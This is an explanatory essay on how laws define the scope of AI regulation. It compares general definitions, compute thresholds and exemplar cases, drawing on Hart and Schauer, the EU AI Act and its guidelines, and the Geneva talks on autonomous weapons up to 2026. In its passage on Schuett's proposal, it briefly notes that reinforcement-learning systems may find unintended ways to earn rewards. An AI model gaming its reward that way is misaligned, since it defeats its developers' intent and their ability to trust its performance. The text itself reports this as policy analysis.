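# Regulating AI by exemplar cases, formal definitions or compute thresholds

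## What a regulatory line does, and three ways to draw one

Laws on artificial intelligence rarely treat all AI systems alike. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, places strict duties on systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and leaves most other systems with few duties or none. States have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, and before they can restrict these weapons they need a way to tell which weapons a restriction would cover. A regulatory line is the test for whether a rule applies to a given system, model or weapon. Legislators can draw one by writing a general definition, setting a numerical threshold, or naming example cases for officials to compare new cases with.

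Where a regulator draws the line can matter more than anything about the system itself. The EU and South Korea both single out powerful AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, but set different thresholds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a model between the two thresholds counts as a "systemic risk" in the EU but falls outside South Korea's class of powerful models.

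### Why a law needs a line

In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2009) starts with the example of a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The limit exists for safety, but it is 55 in rain and in sunshine, in heavy traffic and on an empty road, for cars that can reach 120 and for cars that start to shake at 50. A police officer will ticket a careful driver who does 70 on a dry, empty road, even if the driver explains that the limit is there to make people drive safely and that this was safe driving.

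Speed is a proxy here. It is easy to check and stands in for danger, which the legislature wants to control. To prevent burglaries, many American states likewise make it a crime to possess burglar tools. US securities law makes directors, officers and holders of 10 percent of a company's shares give up any profit from buying and then selling the company's stock within six months. The rule is meant to stop insider trading, but it applies even if they used no inside information.

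A line is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, like the careful driver at 70. It is under-inclusive when it misses cases within its purpose, like someone driving a shaky car at 50 through fog. The same line can be both. Critics of laws against phoning while driving complain that the laws catch drivers who phone and still pay attention, but miss drivers who are eating or following an exciting match on the radio. Schauer holds that any general rule will have some of both faults.

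A law that states only its purpose can be hard to apply consistently. Montana abolished its fixed speed limits and required only that driving be "reasonable and prudent". Drivers, police officers and judges had very different ideas of what that meant, enforcement varied widely, and in 1998 the Montana Supreme Court struck the rule down as too vague. A definite line produces some wrong results, but it lets people know what the law requires of them and gives officials less room to apply it as they please.

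### General words, cases and numbers

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart compared two ways of telling people in advance how to behave. One father tells his son before going to church that men and boys must take off their hats when they enter a church. Another takes off his hat as he goes in and says, "Look: this is the right way to behave on such occasions."

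The second boy has an exemplar, a case that serves as the point of comparison for new cases. He must work out whether to use the same hand, whether it matters how quickly he does it, whether the hat goes under the seat, and whether he may put it back on once he is inside. He will guess most of this correctly, because he knows roughly what adults think important and what sort of occasion this is. But the demonstration does not show him which features count and which are incidental. The first boy has something closer to a general definition, a line drawn in words that state the features a thing must have, so he can apply it to himself without asking anybody.

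Hart argued that general words have less of an advantage over examples than they seem to, and made the point with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or airplanes. Nature and human invention keep producing things that have some features of the plain case and lack others. Rules for interpreting the word cannot remove the doubt, because they also consist of general words. In such cases, Hart wrote, the language of the rule only marks out the plain case as an "authoritative example". The park keeper has to ask whether the new thing resembles a car "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects, which is what the second boy was doing with his father's hat. The words still help, because they put firmer limits than a bare example would on which features the park keeper may consider.

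Hart called this open texture. However smoothly a line works on ordinary cases, its application becomes uncertain at some point. Rule-makers can't escape this for two reasons. They do not know every combination of facts the future will bring, and because of this they have not fully settled what they want. His example is an electric toy car. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet was worth the loss of cars, buses and motorcycles, but had not considered whether it was worth disappointing children with toy cars. Once that question comes up, somebody must choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite.

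Philosophers still discuss whether this is a point about language or about policy. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, traces the phrase to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it for the potential vagueness of words in extreme, imaginary circumstances. On Bix's reading, Hart was mainly making a policy argument for leaving judges some discretion. The chapter gives good support for that reading. Hart held that natural languages are irreducibly open-textured, but he also argued that a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance would be a bad ideal even if someone could write it, because it would decide questions "in the dark".

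The park example probably came from a case about a new technology. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took it from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 Supreme Court case about a man who had moved a stolen airplane across state lines. A federal statute made it a crime to transport a stolen "vehicle" across state lines, and the Court held that an airplane was not a vehicle under the statute.

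A legislature that wants to leave as little open texture as possible can use a number. We can add a third father to Hart's two, who tells his son to take off his hat within ten paces of the altar. The boy has little left to interpret except whose paces count. But a numerical threshold, a line at a value of something measured, may not fit the rule's purpose. Ten paces may have little to do with respect for the church, and the number will stay at ten if someone moves the altar. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil cases at common law where more than twenty dollars is at stake. That was a substantial sum in 1791, and the purpose was to keep small disputes away from juries. Because of inflation, the threshold no longer serves that purpose, but the figure has not changed.

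Lon Fuller, an American contemporary of Hart's, also attacked the park example by appealing to the rule's purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covers this one without asking what the rule is for. He thought the same was true of cases that look plain. Schauer finds another of Fuller's examples sharper. A railway station bans sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a delayed train. The passenger was clearly asleep, so the rule's words cover the case but its purpose does not.

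Schauer's answer to Fuller seems right. The truck is a puzzle only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the vehicle rule. So the rule's words do separate the cases it covers from those it doesn't, though sometimes badly.

American courts have gone both ways on whether a judge may correct the result. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868) the Supreme Court refused to apply a law against obstructing the mail to a Kentucky officer who had boarded a steamboat to arrest a mail carrier under indictment for murder. In *United States v. Locke* (1985) it enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" to the letter, although Congress had obviously meant to include the last day of the year.

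Decided cases greatly overstate how often a legal line is unclear, because disputes reach judges when both sides think they have a chance. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* illustrates this with the Super Scoop, then the largest dredge in the world, which was digging out Boston Harbor when a worker on it, Willard Stewart, was injured. Whether Stewart could sue for negligence depended on whether the dredge was a "vessel". It floated and had a captain and crew, but it could barely move without a tow. The Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2005 that it was a vessel. Nobody goes to court over whether an ocean liner is a vessel, because nobody would expect to win by denying it.

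That comfort is less certain for AI. Hart allowed that the future is harder to foresee in some fields of conduct than in others, and ships change more slowly than AI does.

### Rules, standards and where exemplars fit

Lawyers also classify legal norms by when their content is decided. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55, sets it before anyone acts. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves much of it to whoever judges the case afterwards. A rule therefore takes more effort to write than a standard but less to interpret. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), a paper on how copyright law should treat the training of language models, argues for standards because a fixed rule risks being over- or under-inclusive and can quickly become obsolete. It adds that courts often rely on standards where the effects of a new technology are uncertain.

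Hart explained when each is suitable. A flat rule against killing works because very few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life, and the law can state the exceptions, such as self-defence, fairly simply. Nobody could write a comparable rule for carefulness. Stopping, looking and listening at a crossing is typical due care, but it is useless where looking would not avert the danger, and it may be wrong for a driver taking a severely bleeding man to the hospital. English and American law therefore uses a standard of due care, and people sometimes learn what it required of them only from a court.

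An exemplar differs from both a rule and a standard because it settles one case and leaves open how far that decision extends. It can support a rule, as the car does for the ban on vehicles, by giving officials something to compare with when the rule's wording doesn't settle a case. It can also support a standard, as stopping and looking does for due care. A precedent is an exemplar that binds later decision-makers because an authority decided it. A series of court precedents can make a vague standard nearly as definite as a statute.

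Drafters have a standing objection to defining things this way. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites ISO 704, an international standard on terminology, for the principle that a definition should state a concept's indispensable features, and that listing its instances is inadequate. This is sound advice for explaining what a word means, but it is weaker as advice about law if Hart is right that officials compare new cases with plain ones anyway when the stated features don't settle the matter. A drafter can still choose whether to name those plain cases or leave officials to supply their own.

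### Why AI models are hard to sort

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, billions of them in a modern language model, which a computer has adjusted little by little until the model's outputs fit a huge body of data well. An AI system, such as a chatbot, is a model together with the software around it. Developers choose the data, the training method and the amount of computation, but they don't program each ability, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do. Success on a task shows that the model can do it, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better-worded request, more time or access to a tool such as a web browser may bring out the ability. A model's abilities can also change after release, as developers train it further and connect it to new tools, and better methods let a new model match an older one with much less computation. A legislator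 who wants to draw a line around dangerous abilities must therefore either wait until a model exists and can be tested, or use a proxy whose connection with ability weakens from year to year.

### Five questions for any line

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived six requirements for a legal definition, mostly from principles of EU and US law. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It should also be precise, understandable, practicable (officials can apply it with little effort, using information they typically have) and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. To compare definitions with numerical thresholds and exemplars over several years, it helps to recast these requirements as questions and to add evasion and authority.

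1. Does the line still sort correctly after the technology moves? A line may fit its purpose on the day a legislature adopts it and drift away afterwards with no change in its wording, as the twenty-dollar threshold did.

2. Can people tell in advance where they stand? Montana's drivers could not. For a company building an AI model, "in advance" may have to mean before training starts, when the money is not yet spent and the model's abilities are still unknown.

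3. Can it be dodged? An exact line tells everyone exactly where to stop. Corporate insiders who wait until the six months are over keep their profits under the securities rule, whatever they knew when they traded. A vague standard is harder to plan around, for the same reason that it is harder to obey.

4. What does it cost to update? Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes "ossification" in American government: agencies must go through so many procedures to make or change a regulation that they become unable or unwilling to revise it, and the law falls out of date. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to the general principles of the common law, which judges adjust case by case. That lowers the cost of each change, but the adjustment has to wait until somebody brings a lawsuit.

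5. Who has authority to apply it? Hart compared a court to the official scorer in a game. Once there is a scorer the players' own tallies no longer count, and in a sense "the score is what the scorer says it is", though the scorer still has a duty to follow the scoring rule and may get it wrong. The more a line depends on judgment, the more turns on who does the judging. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* points to one danger where courts defer to outside technical guidelines: if they lean too heavily on guidelines that an industry has shaped, its dominant firms may bend those guidelines to their own interests.

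## Defining AI in general words

Legislators rarely write a definition of AI from scratch. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy group Aspen Digital, traces almost every definition in existing or proposed law to one of four families. The oldest began with the US defence authorization act of 2018. Another, which includes the EU AI Act's definition of an "AI system", began in 2019 with the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that agrees on common policy standards. A third, used in laws on "automated decision systems", began with the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a US bill that never passed. The newest, for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, began with the AI Act.

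Three very different systems help show what a general definition of AI covers. A lender's spreadsheet scores loan applicants by logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. It estimates the chance of default, p, as p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)), where the x's are facts about the applicant, such as income and existing debts. The lender enters past loans, and the spreadsheet finds the values of a and the b's that best fit who defaulted and who repaid. An older type of chess program looks several moves ahead, assumes both sides choose their best replies (a method called minimax), and rates the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote. A language-model agent takes a goal from a user, such as planning a trip, then works out the steps, searches the web, writes emails and makes bookings.

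| Definition | Loan regression | Chess program | Language-model agent | Words that do the sorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US defence act, 2018 | probably covered | covered | covered | "cognitive task", "planning" |
| OECD, 2019 | covered | covered | covered | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" |
| AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | covered | unclear | covered | "infers" |
| AI Act with the Commission's guidelines, 2025 | unclear | not covered | covered | the Commission's examples |
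| Algorithmic Accountability bill, 2022 | covered, with duties for large lenders | covered, no duties | covered, duties depend on use | "critical decision" |
| AI Act, general-purpose model | not covered | not covered | the model inside it is covered | "wide range of distinct tasks" |

### Five descriptions in the US defence act

Congress put five descriptions of AI into section 238(g) of the defence act, and a system needs to match only one. They cover:

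- systems that work in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learn from data
- systems for tasks that need human-like abilities such as perception, planning or communication
- systems that people designed to think or act like a human, neural networks among them
- any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task"
- systems that act rationally, such as a software agent that reaches its goals by planning and reasoning

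The agent fits nearly all of these, although Congress wrote them four years before ChatGPT. The loan regression qualifies if judging a borrower is a cognitive task. Mark Dalton, who wrote the chapter on this definition in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, thinks "cognitive task" could cover basic statistical models and hand-written rules.

The broad definition suited the Defense Department, which needed a shared vocabulary for planning and budgeting its AI projects, and wrongly including a project did little damage. Dalton worries about "AI washing", where people label ordinary software as AI to win funding. Companies facing a regulation have the opposite incentive, so a definition that works for spending may work badly for imposing duties. The 2018 definition has spread anyway. Nathan Walker, another of the handbook's contributors, notes that a 2025 White House budget office memorandum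 on AI use in federal agencies still refers to it, although Congress had by then passed a newer definition based on the OECD's.

### One word in the AI Act

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" that can, for "human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Less than two months before ChatGPT came out, O'Shaughnessy (2022) pointed out in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that this arguably left out systems that generate text or images. OECD countries approved a revised definition in November 2023, and OECD (2024) explained it in a memorandum. The revision added "content" to the outputs, made the objectives "explicit or implicit", and required that a system "infers" from its input how to generate its outputs.

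Article 3(1) of the AI Act follows the revised wording closely. In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), officials divide it into seven elements, and most of these exclude almost nothing:

- "Machine-based" covers anything that computes, including quantum computers and even biological ones.
- "Varying levels of autonomy" rules out only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs typed input but produces its own output is autonomous enough.
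- "May exhibit adaptiveness" is optional because of the "may".
- The objectives can be explicit or implicit, which leaves nothing out.
- The outputs come after "such as", so the list is open.
- The outputs must be able to influence "physical or virtual environments", and virtual environments include data flows.

The remaining term is "infers", which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new input. The Commission reads the word more broadly, to include the building phase, when a system derives a model from data. On that reading, the loan regression meets the condition, because the spreadsheet calculated its weights from past loans.

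Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher who reviews the revised OECD text for Adams and colleagues, thinks the word "infer" was a mistake because it suggests to most readers a mind that reasons. She also argues that it includes and excludes the wrong systems. A traditional weather forecast, which computes tomorrow's temperatures from the equations of physics, fits the definition, although few people would call it AI. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not infer in either the everyday or the technical sense.

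### What the Commission left out

Legislators tried to clarify the word in Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. The recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" alongside machine learning, and much software of that kind consists of rules that people wrote.

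The Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines on the definition. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and the final text is dated 29 July. The guidelines exclude four groups of systems, each with a short description and examples: those that improve mathematical optimization, basic data processing, classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good-enough answers) and simple prediction. The excluded systems include a customer database, a sales dashboard and a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The guidelines count an email spam filter and a robot arm that learns to grasp by trial and error as AI systems.

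The Commission's examples also include a chess program that uses minimax with a hand-written evaluation formula. The Commission does not count it as AI, because it applies predefined rules and does not need to learn from data. But the Commission does count early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which also applied rules, supplied by doctors, without learning from data. It also lists searching among the operations by which such systems reason, and minimax searches through moves. It is hard to find a principle that includes the diagnosis systems but excludes the chess program.

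The loan regression is even harder to classify. The Commission excludes systems that "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", reasoning that they do not go beyond basic data processing. If software that speeds up a regression is too basic to be AI, a plain regression should be too. However, the Commission's examples of these excluded systems involve climate simulation and satellite bandwidth, where the software saves computing time and makes no decisions about people. Its examples of AI also include fraud detectors trained on labelled transactions, which a bank could build with the same formula as the loan score.

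An official classifying this spreadsheet would be in the position of Hart's park keeper, having to ask whether it is more like the fraud detector or the satellite. The Commission comes close to admitting this when it writes that exhaustive lists are impossible and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. Its examples aren't precedents either, since the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

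Two of the tests in the Commission's guidelines have odd consequences. The first treats it as a sign that a system is basic if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years", which will eventually be true of any successful technique. The second excludes systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Read literally, it would exempt an elaborate neural network that predicted no better than an average, even though such a system may need regulating more than one that works.

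These details matter because the Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but a system that falls outside the definition is not covered. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report warned in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that an exclusion in the February draft could remove many systems from the Act that would otherwise have high-risk duties, though it added that courts and market authorities might not follow the guidelines.

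### Schuett's case against defining AI

Schuett had predicted much of this trouble. He tested existing definitions of AI against his six requirements, and they failed the three that matter most:

- They are over-inclusive. Game-playing programs achieve goals in the world and need no regulation, and proportionality in EU law forbids covering more than the purpose needs.
- Some are under-inclusive. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that can't recognize pedestrians is not AI.
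- They are imprecise, because they replace "intelligence" with another word, such as "goal", that is no easier to pin down. Legal certainty, like the American doctrine against vague statutes, demands that people can know their duties.

Whether they are understandable and practicable he thought debatable. They passed only on flexibility.

Schuett argues that "AI" is vaguer than most legal terms, and that leaving its definition to the courts only changes who has to solve the problem. This is his answer to the objection that courts already cope with many vague words. He comes from a civil-law country, and grants that lawyers from common-law countries are more comfortable leaving the definition to the courts.

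He proposes instead to start from the risk and define whatever causes it. The cause is sometimes a technique, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and may find unintended ways to earn them. It can also be an application, such as facial recognition, or a capability, such as acting on the physical world. None of these is enough on its own, since a vending machine and an industrial robot both act on the physical world. So he combines them, as in a regulation that applies to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning".

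This approach handles the loan regression well because the application is credit scoring and the technique is supervised learning, meaning learning from examples with known answers. It does not cover the chess program. The agent has no single application, but its capabilities help classify it. Schuett compared a virtual assistant that reminds people of birthdays with one that can buy things, and that distinction is still useful for separating chatbots from agents.

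Technique is the weak part of a general definition of AI. Developers train a language model to predict missing or next words in ordinary text, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. The Commission classifies this "self-supervised" learning as unsupervised, while other writers call it supervised. A law limited to supervised learning would therefore face a dispute over whether it covered large language models. Schuett admitted that he did not know how long definitions of techniques would last.

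Capabilities can also be hard to define. For more advanced AI, he suggested regulating "recursive self-improvement", which he defined as an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance, but a chess program that learns by playing against itself meets that definition.

### Uses and impacts instead of technology

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) go further in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, advising regulators to target uses and impacts and to rely on technical features only as a last resort. A task-specific system, like the loan regression, predicts one thing, and its developers know what it is for. Such systems raise similar worries about fairness and transparency whether they screen tenants or job applicants, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts or help with hiring, and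 these uses raise different problems. The uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size, and rules based on those end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

They found US state bills that confuse predictive AI with generative AI. A New York bill defines AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, but its provisions against the theft of model weights are clearly meant for generative models. New Mexico's HB 60 has the opposite problem. Its definition includes systems that generate content, but it requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which suits a credit score but makes very little sense for a chatbot.

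Legal definitions based on a technique also encourage evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops targets plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to radiation and chemicals, which cause random mutations, and got commercially desirable traits. According to Wang and colleagues, these crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covers.

They would still allow a technical line under three conditions: rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits of the line outweigh its costs. They think engineered pandemics and other catastrophic risks may qualify, because a rule on use would come too late. This exception is broader than it looks, because an agent that can plan and act across many fields may do harm in a use that nobody chose for it. A regulator who waits for the use to be settled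 may then have no use on which to base a duty.

### The case for a wide gate

Critics often complain that broad definitions of AI would cover a spreadsheet. B Cavello, who advised Senator Ron Wyden on algorithmic accountability and contributed to the handbook by Adams and colleagues, replies that a spreadsheet is a consequential technology when people use it to make consequential decisions. The 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act covers almost any computation whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". But it imposes duties only on companies above a certain size, and only for "critical decisions" in areas such as employment, housing, health care and financial services, so a chess program meets the definition but triggers no duties.

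California's privacy agency adopted a variant in September 2025. Its rules on automated decision-making exempt spreadsheets and calculators, "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking". The loan spreadsheet is exempt if an employee understands the score, weighs other information and has the authority to overrule it. Otherwise the rules apply, whatever mathematics the spreadsheet uses. A company could try to avoid them by overstating the employee's role. In the handbook, Ben Winters raises the same worry about the 2019 bill, whose wording let companies escape by describing their processes as less automated than they were.

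O'Shaughnessy also recommends a broad scope by default, because simple methods can do as much harm as complex ones. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school exams, UK regulators used a statistical algorithm to set students' grades. The algorithm used decades-old methods, so a definition limited to complex modern systems would not have covered it, yet the outcry over bias and secrecy led senior civil servants to resign.

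The AI Act also defines AI broadly. The European Commission expects the Act to impose no duties on the "vast majority" of AI systems, because the duties depend on a system's risk class. The Commission's exclusions from the definition are therefore hard to justify. The risk classes can still exempt a harmless program that the definition includes, but they cannot cover a harmful one that it excludes.

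Broad definitions also cause problems. In 2017 New York City set up a task force on the city's automated decision systems, and O'Shaughnessy recounts how a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the group had narrowed its goal to deciding which systems should be subject to oversight. A broad definition also shifts the difficulty to terms like "critical decision", which need definitions of their own. Nicholas Garcia, an editor of the handbook, observes that these companion terms often determine what a law covers. He suggests that some laws could leave out AI altogether, much as the law professors Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley had argued about robots.

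### Which words have aged

The parts of these definitions that became outdated fastest described what AI produced, or how people directed it, when they were drafted. The OECD replaced its closed list of outputs after four years, and the same revision dropped "human-defined objectives". The second change now looks wise because agents set their own intermediate goals, even if Mitchell is right that nobody can say exactly what an "implicit objective" is. The AI Act's open list of outputs ("such as") should last longer.

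The vaguest wording has held up best. The defence act's five descriptions easily cover today's agents, as Schuett's high mark for flexibility would suggest, but they also cover so much else that they are little help in deciding what counts as AI. "Infers" still clearly covers language models, but it is hard to apply to old and simple methods, and the Commission's test of long use will make that worse. The computer scientist John McCarthy complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". Under the guidelines, a technique could similarly drop out of the Act because it had become common.

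Definitions based on decisions needed no amendment when generative AI arrived, because they did not describe the technology. Agents may be harder for them to cover. Cavello notes that the 2022 bill does not define "decision", and a lawyer could argue that software that only books, buys or deletes something has not made one.

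## Negotiating a definition of autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty has separate protocols on particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and its members can add more. The meetings work by consensus, so states cannot settle a disputed definition by a vote, as a parliament can, and a single objecting state can block a text.

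Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the members asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Two more meetings followed, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. Government delegations make the decisions, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups can attend and speak.

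### Whether to define the weapons first

For years, some governments in the group wanted to define autonomous weapons before discussing rules for them. Others expected that the definition would never be settled, since a government that disliked the rules could always object to it.

Russia argued in a 2017 working paper that the main problem was the lack of working samples, meaning in effect that the group had no exemplar to reason from. It acknowledged that states had banned other weapons preemptively, but thought this class was too broad and too poorly understood for that.

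Other governments offered general definitions. In 2017 the Netherlands proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria, once a human has deployed it and nobody can stop the attack. In 2018 China listed five features: a lethal payload, no human control throughout the task, no way to stop the device, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn beyond what people expected. Hardly any weapon has all five, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban based on China's definition would have restricted armies very little.

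The ICRC took the opposite approach. In 2016 it described an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It knew that this covered weapons already in service, including rapid-fire guns on warships that shoot at incoming missiles automatically, and loitering munitions, which are small armed drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. The ICRC thought that including such weapons was an advantage, because states could then ask what made some of them acceptable. The United States also argued from existing devices, and in a 2018 working paper it cited mines that destroy or deactivate themselves as evidence that autonomous functions can protect civilians. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2022), a paper for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, used ten existing weapons to show how varied they were and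 how their range of targets and areas of operation had grown.

So the disagreement was partly about which cases people had in mind. Someone picturing a machine that nobody can stop will see no hurry to regulate, while someone picturing a loitering munition will be thinking of a weapon that armies can already buy.

The group got past this by lowering the standard for the description. In 2019 it agreed that autonomy in identifying, selecting or engaging a target was among the features that mattered. In 2023 the CCW's members told it to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result might be a treaty or something weaker. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. It contained a working characterization, a provisional description that would let work on the rules begin. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation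 of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed the definition among the main disagreements and thought the group might not reach consensus at all.

Pakistan gave the best defence of this approach on 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records Pakistan's delegate saying that the paragraph marks out what the group is discussing and neither prohibits nor permits anything, and that the rules come later in the text. The delegate argued that the wording therefore did not have to be watertight, and that no protocol of the convention had begun with a perfect description.

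### From the rolling text to paragraph 25

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The characterization is in paragraph 25, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, reproduces its opening sentence. The table compares it with the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

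| Point | Rolling text, December 2025 | Paragraph 25, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of the system | a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| What it does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
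| Death | not in the opening sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human role | no intervention by a human operator in these tasks | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |
| A human sets only the target's characteristics | still covered | still covered |
| A human picks the specific target or group | no separate provision | not covered |
| A use that kills nobody | still covered | still covered |
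| Later changes | left open | left open |

Sub-paragraphs A to C follow the opening sentence and deal with the last four rows. The wording had already narrowed before December. A system now has to identify, select and engage a target. Norway recalled that identifying a target had once been only an alternative feature, and called requiring all three a big concession.

### What a weapon can do and what it is for

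In the final week, India and Israel asked the group to replace "can" with "designed to". Israel argued that weapons treaties usually classify weapons by design because design shows the intended use. China wanted a narrower test that would cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". According to the United Nations transcript, its example was a device that marks targets or lights up a battlefield. Such a device might hit and kill somebody in extreme circumstances, and could then count as a lethal autonomous weapon under a test of capability.

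The chair answered with another weapon, the 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot at aircraft but proved very effective against tanks. Norway added that designers' intentions are hard to prove. Most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect such as an explosion, so a test of whether their makers meant them to kill people would cover only anti-personnel weapons.

The CCW's own protocol on incendiary weapons supports the chair. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, and leaves out those whose incendiary effects are incidental. White phosphorus causes severe burns, but armies also use it to make smoke, so munitions containing it can fall outside the protocol. India acknowledged the disputes over this wording, but maintained that "designed to" without "primarily" would work differently.

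Just before the group adopted the report, the chair read several understandings into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and the characterization does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. The group had considered both tests but not adopted them.

The capability test is hard to avoid by relabelling a weapon, but it may cover too much. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old phrase "functionally integrated" excluded the station from the definition. The phrase "operating together" might include it, along with every sensor in a network that could contribute to an attack. In such a network, the sensor that finds a target one day may only confirm one the next, so nobody can say in advance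 which combination is the weapon. Many states have a treaty duty to review new weapons before using them, so they might have to review equipment that is not a weapon.

The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and the weather station gives good reason for doubt. Software raises a difficulty that the 88-millimetre gun did not. An update could give a remotely piloted drone the ability to choose targets, and paragraph 25 does not settle whether the drone was "capable" of this before the update.

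### Choosing a target and describing one

The hardest argument was over what a human must decide before launch for the weapon to fall outside the characterization. The December text had only one sentence on this, under which a system is covered even if a human operator has set the parameters of its target. By the summer the chair had added a second sentence, which excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target" or group of targets themselves.

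Brazil understood this sentence as a way to exclude fire-and-forget weapons, such as a missile that homes in on a tank after the gunner has picked it and fired. Norway said that some delegations also wanted to exclude automatic guns on warships. It did not mind including both kinds, because they raise few worries about human control and later rules could deal with them. It also warned that a scope is easier to narrow later than to widen. This is close to the argument for a broad definition of AI with narrow duties.

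Pakistan pointed out that armies usually define a group of targets by its characteristics, so if "all tanks" counts as a group, the second sentence cancels the first. Pakistan's "paradigm case" was a munition that is sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period and selects what to hit and when. The new sentence could exclude this weapon from the definition. The ICRC gave the example of "tanks in general", and Switzerland that of all the tanks in a populated area over an extended period. The ICRC and others wanted the wording "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to choose each one. The chair preferred "specific group of targets", because the other order would treat each member as an individual target and make the word "group" pointless.

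Brazil worried that even if a human picked one specific target, the munition could search for it for hours or days. By the time it struck, the situation that the human had judged might have changed completely, for instance because civilians had arrived. Brazil therefore proposed to exclude a system only if the human also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

That afternoon the chair put a shorter version, "the moment of engagement", on the screen. The United Kingdom objected that nobody fixes the exact moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided bomb strikes. Singapore said the same of missiles and torpedoes, whose targets move. Turkey complained that the characterization would now cover fire-and-forget systems, but Pakistan called the addition the most important improvement in the text. The United Kingdom suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances",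 which Brazil also preferred. South Korea found even that too exact, since commanders can only anticipate the circumstances of a battle.

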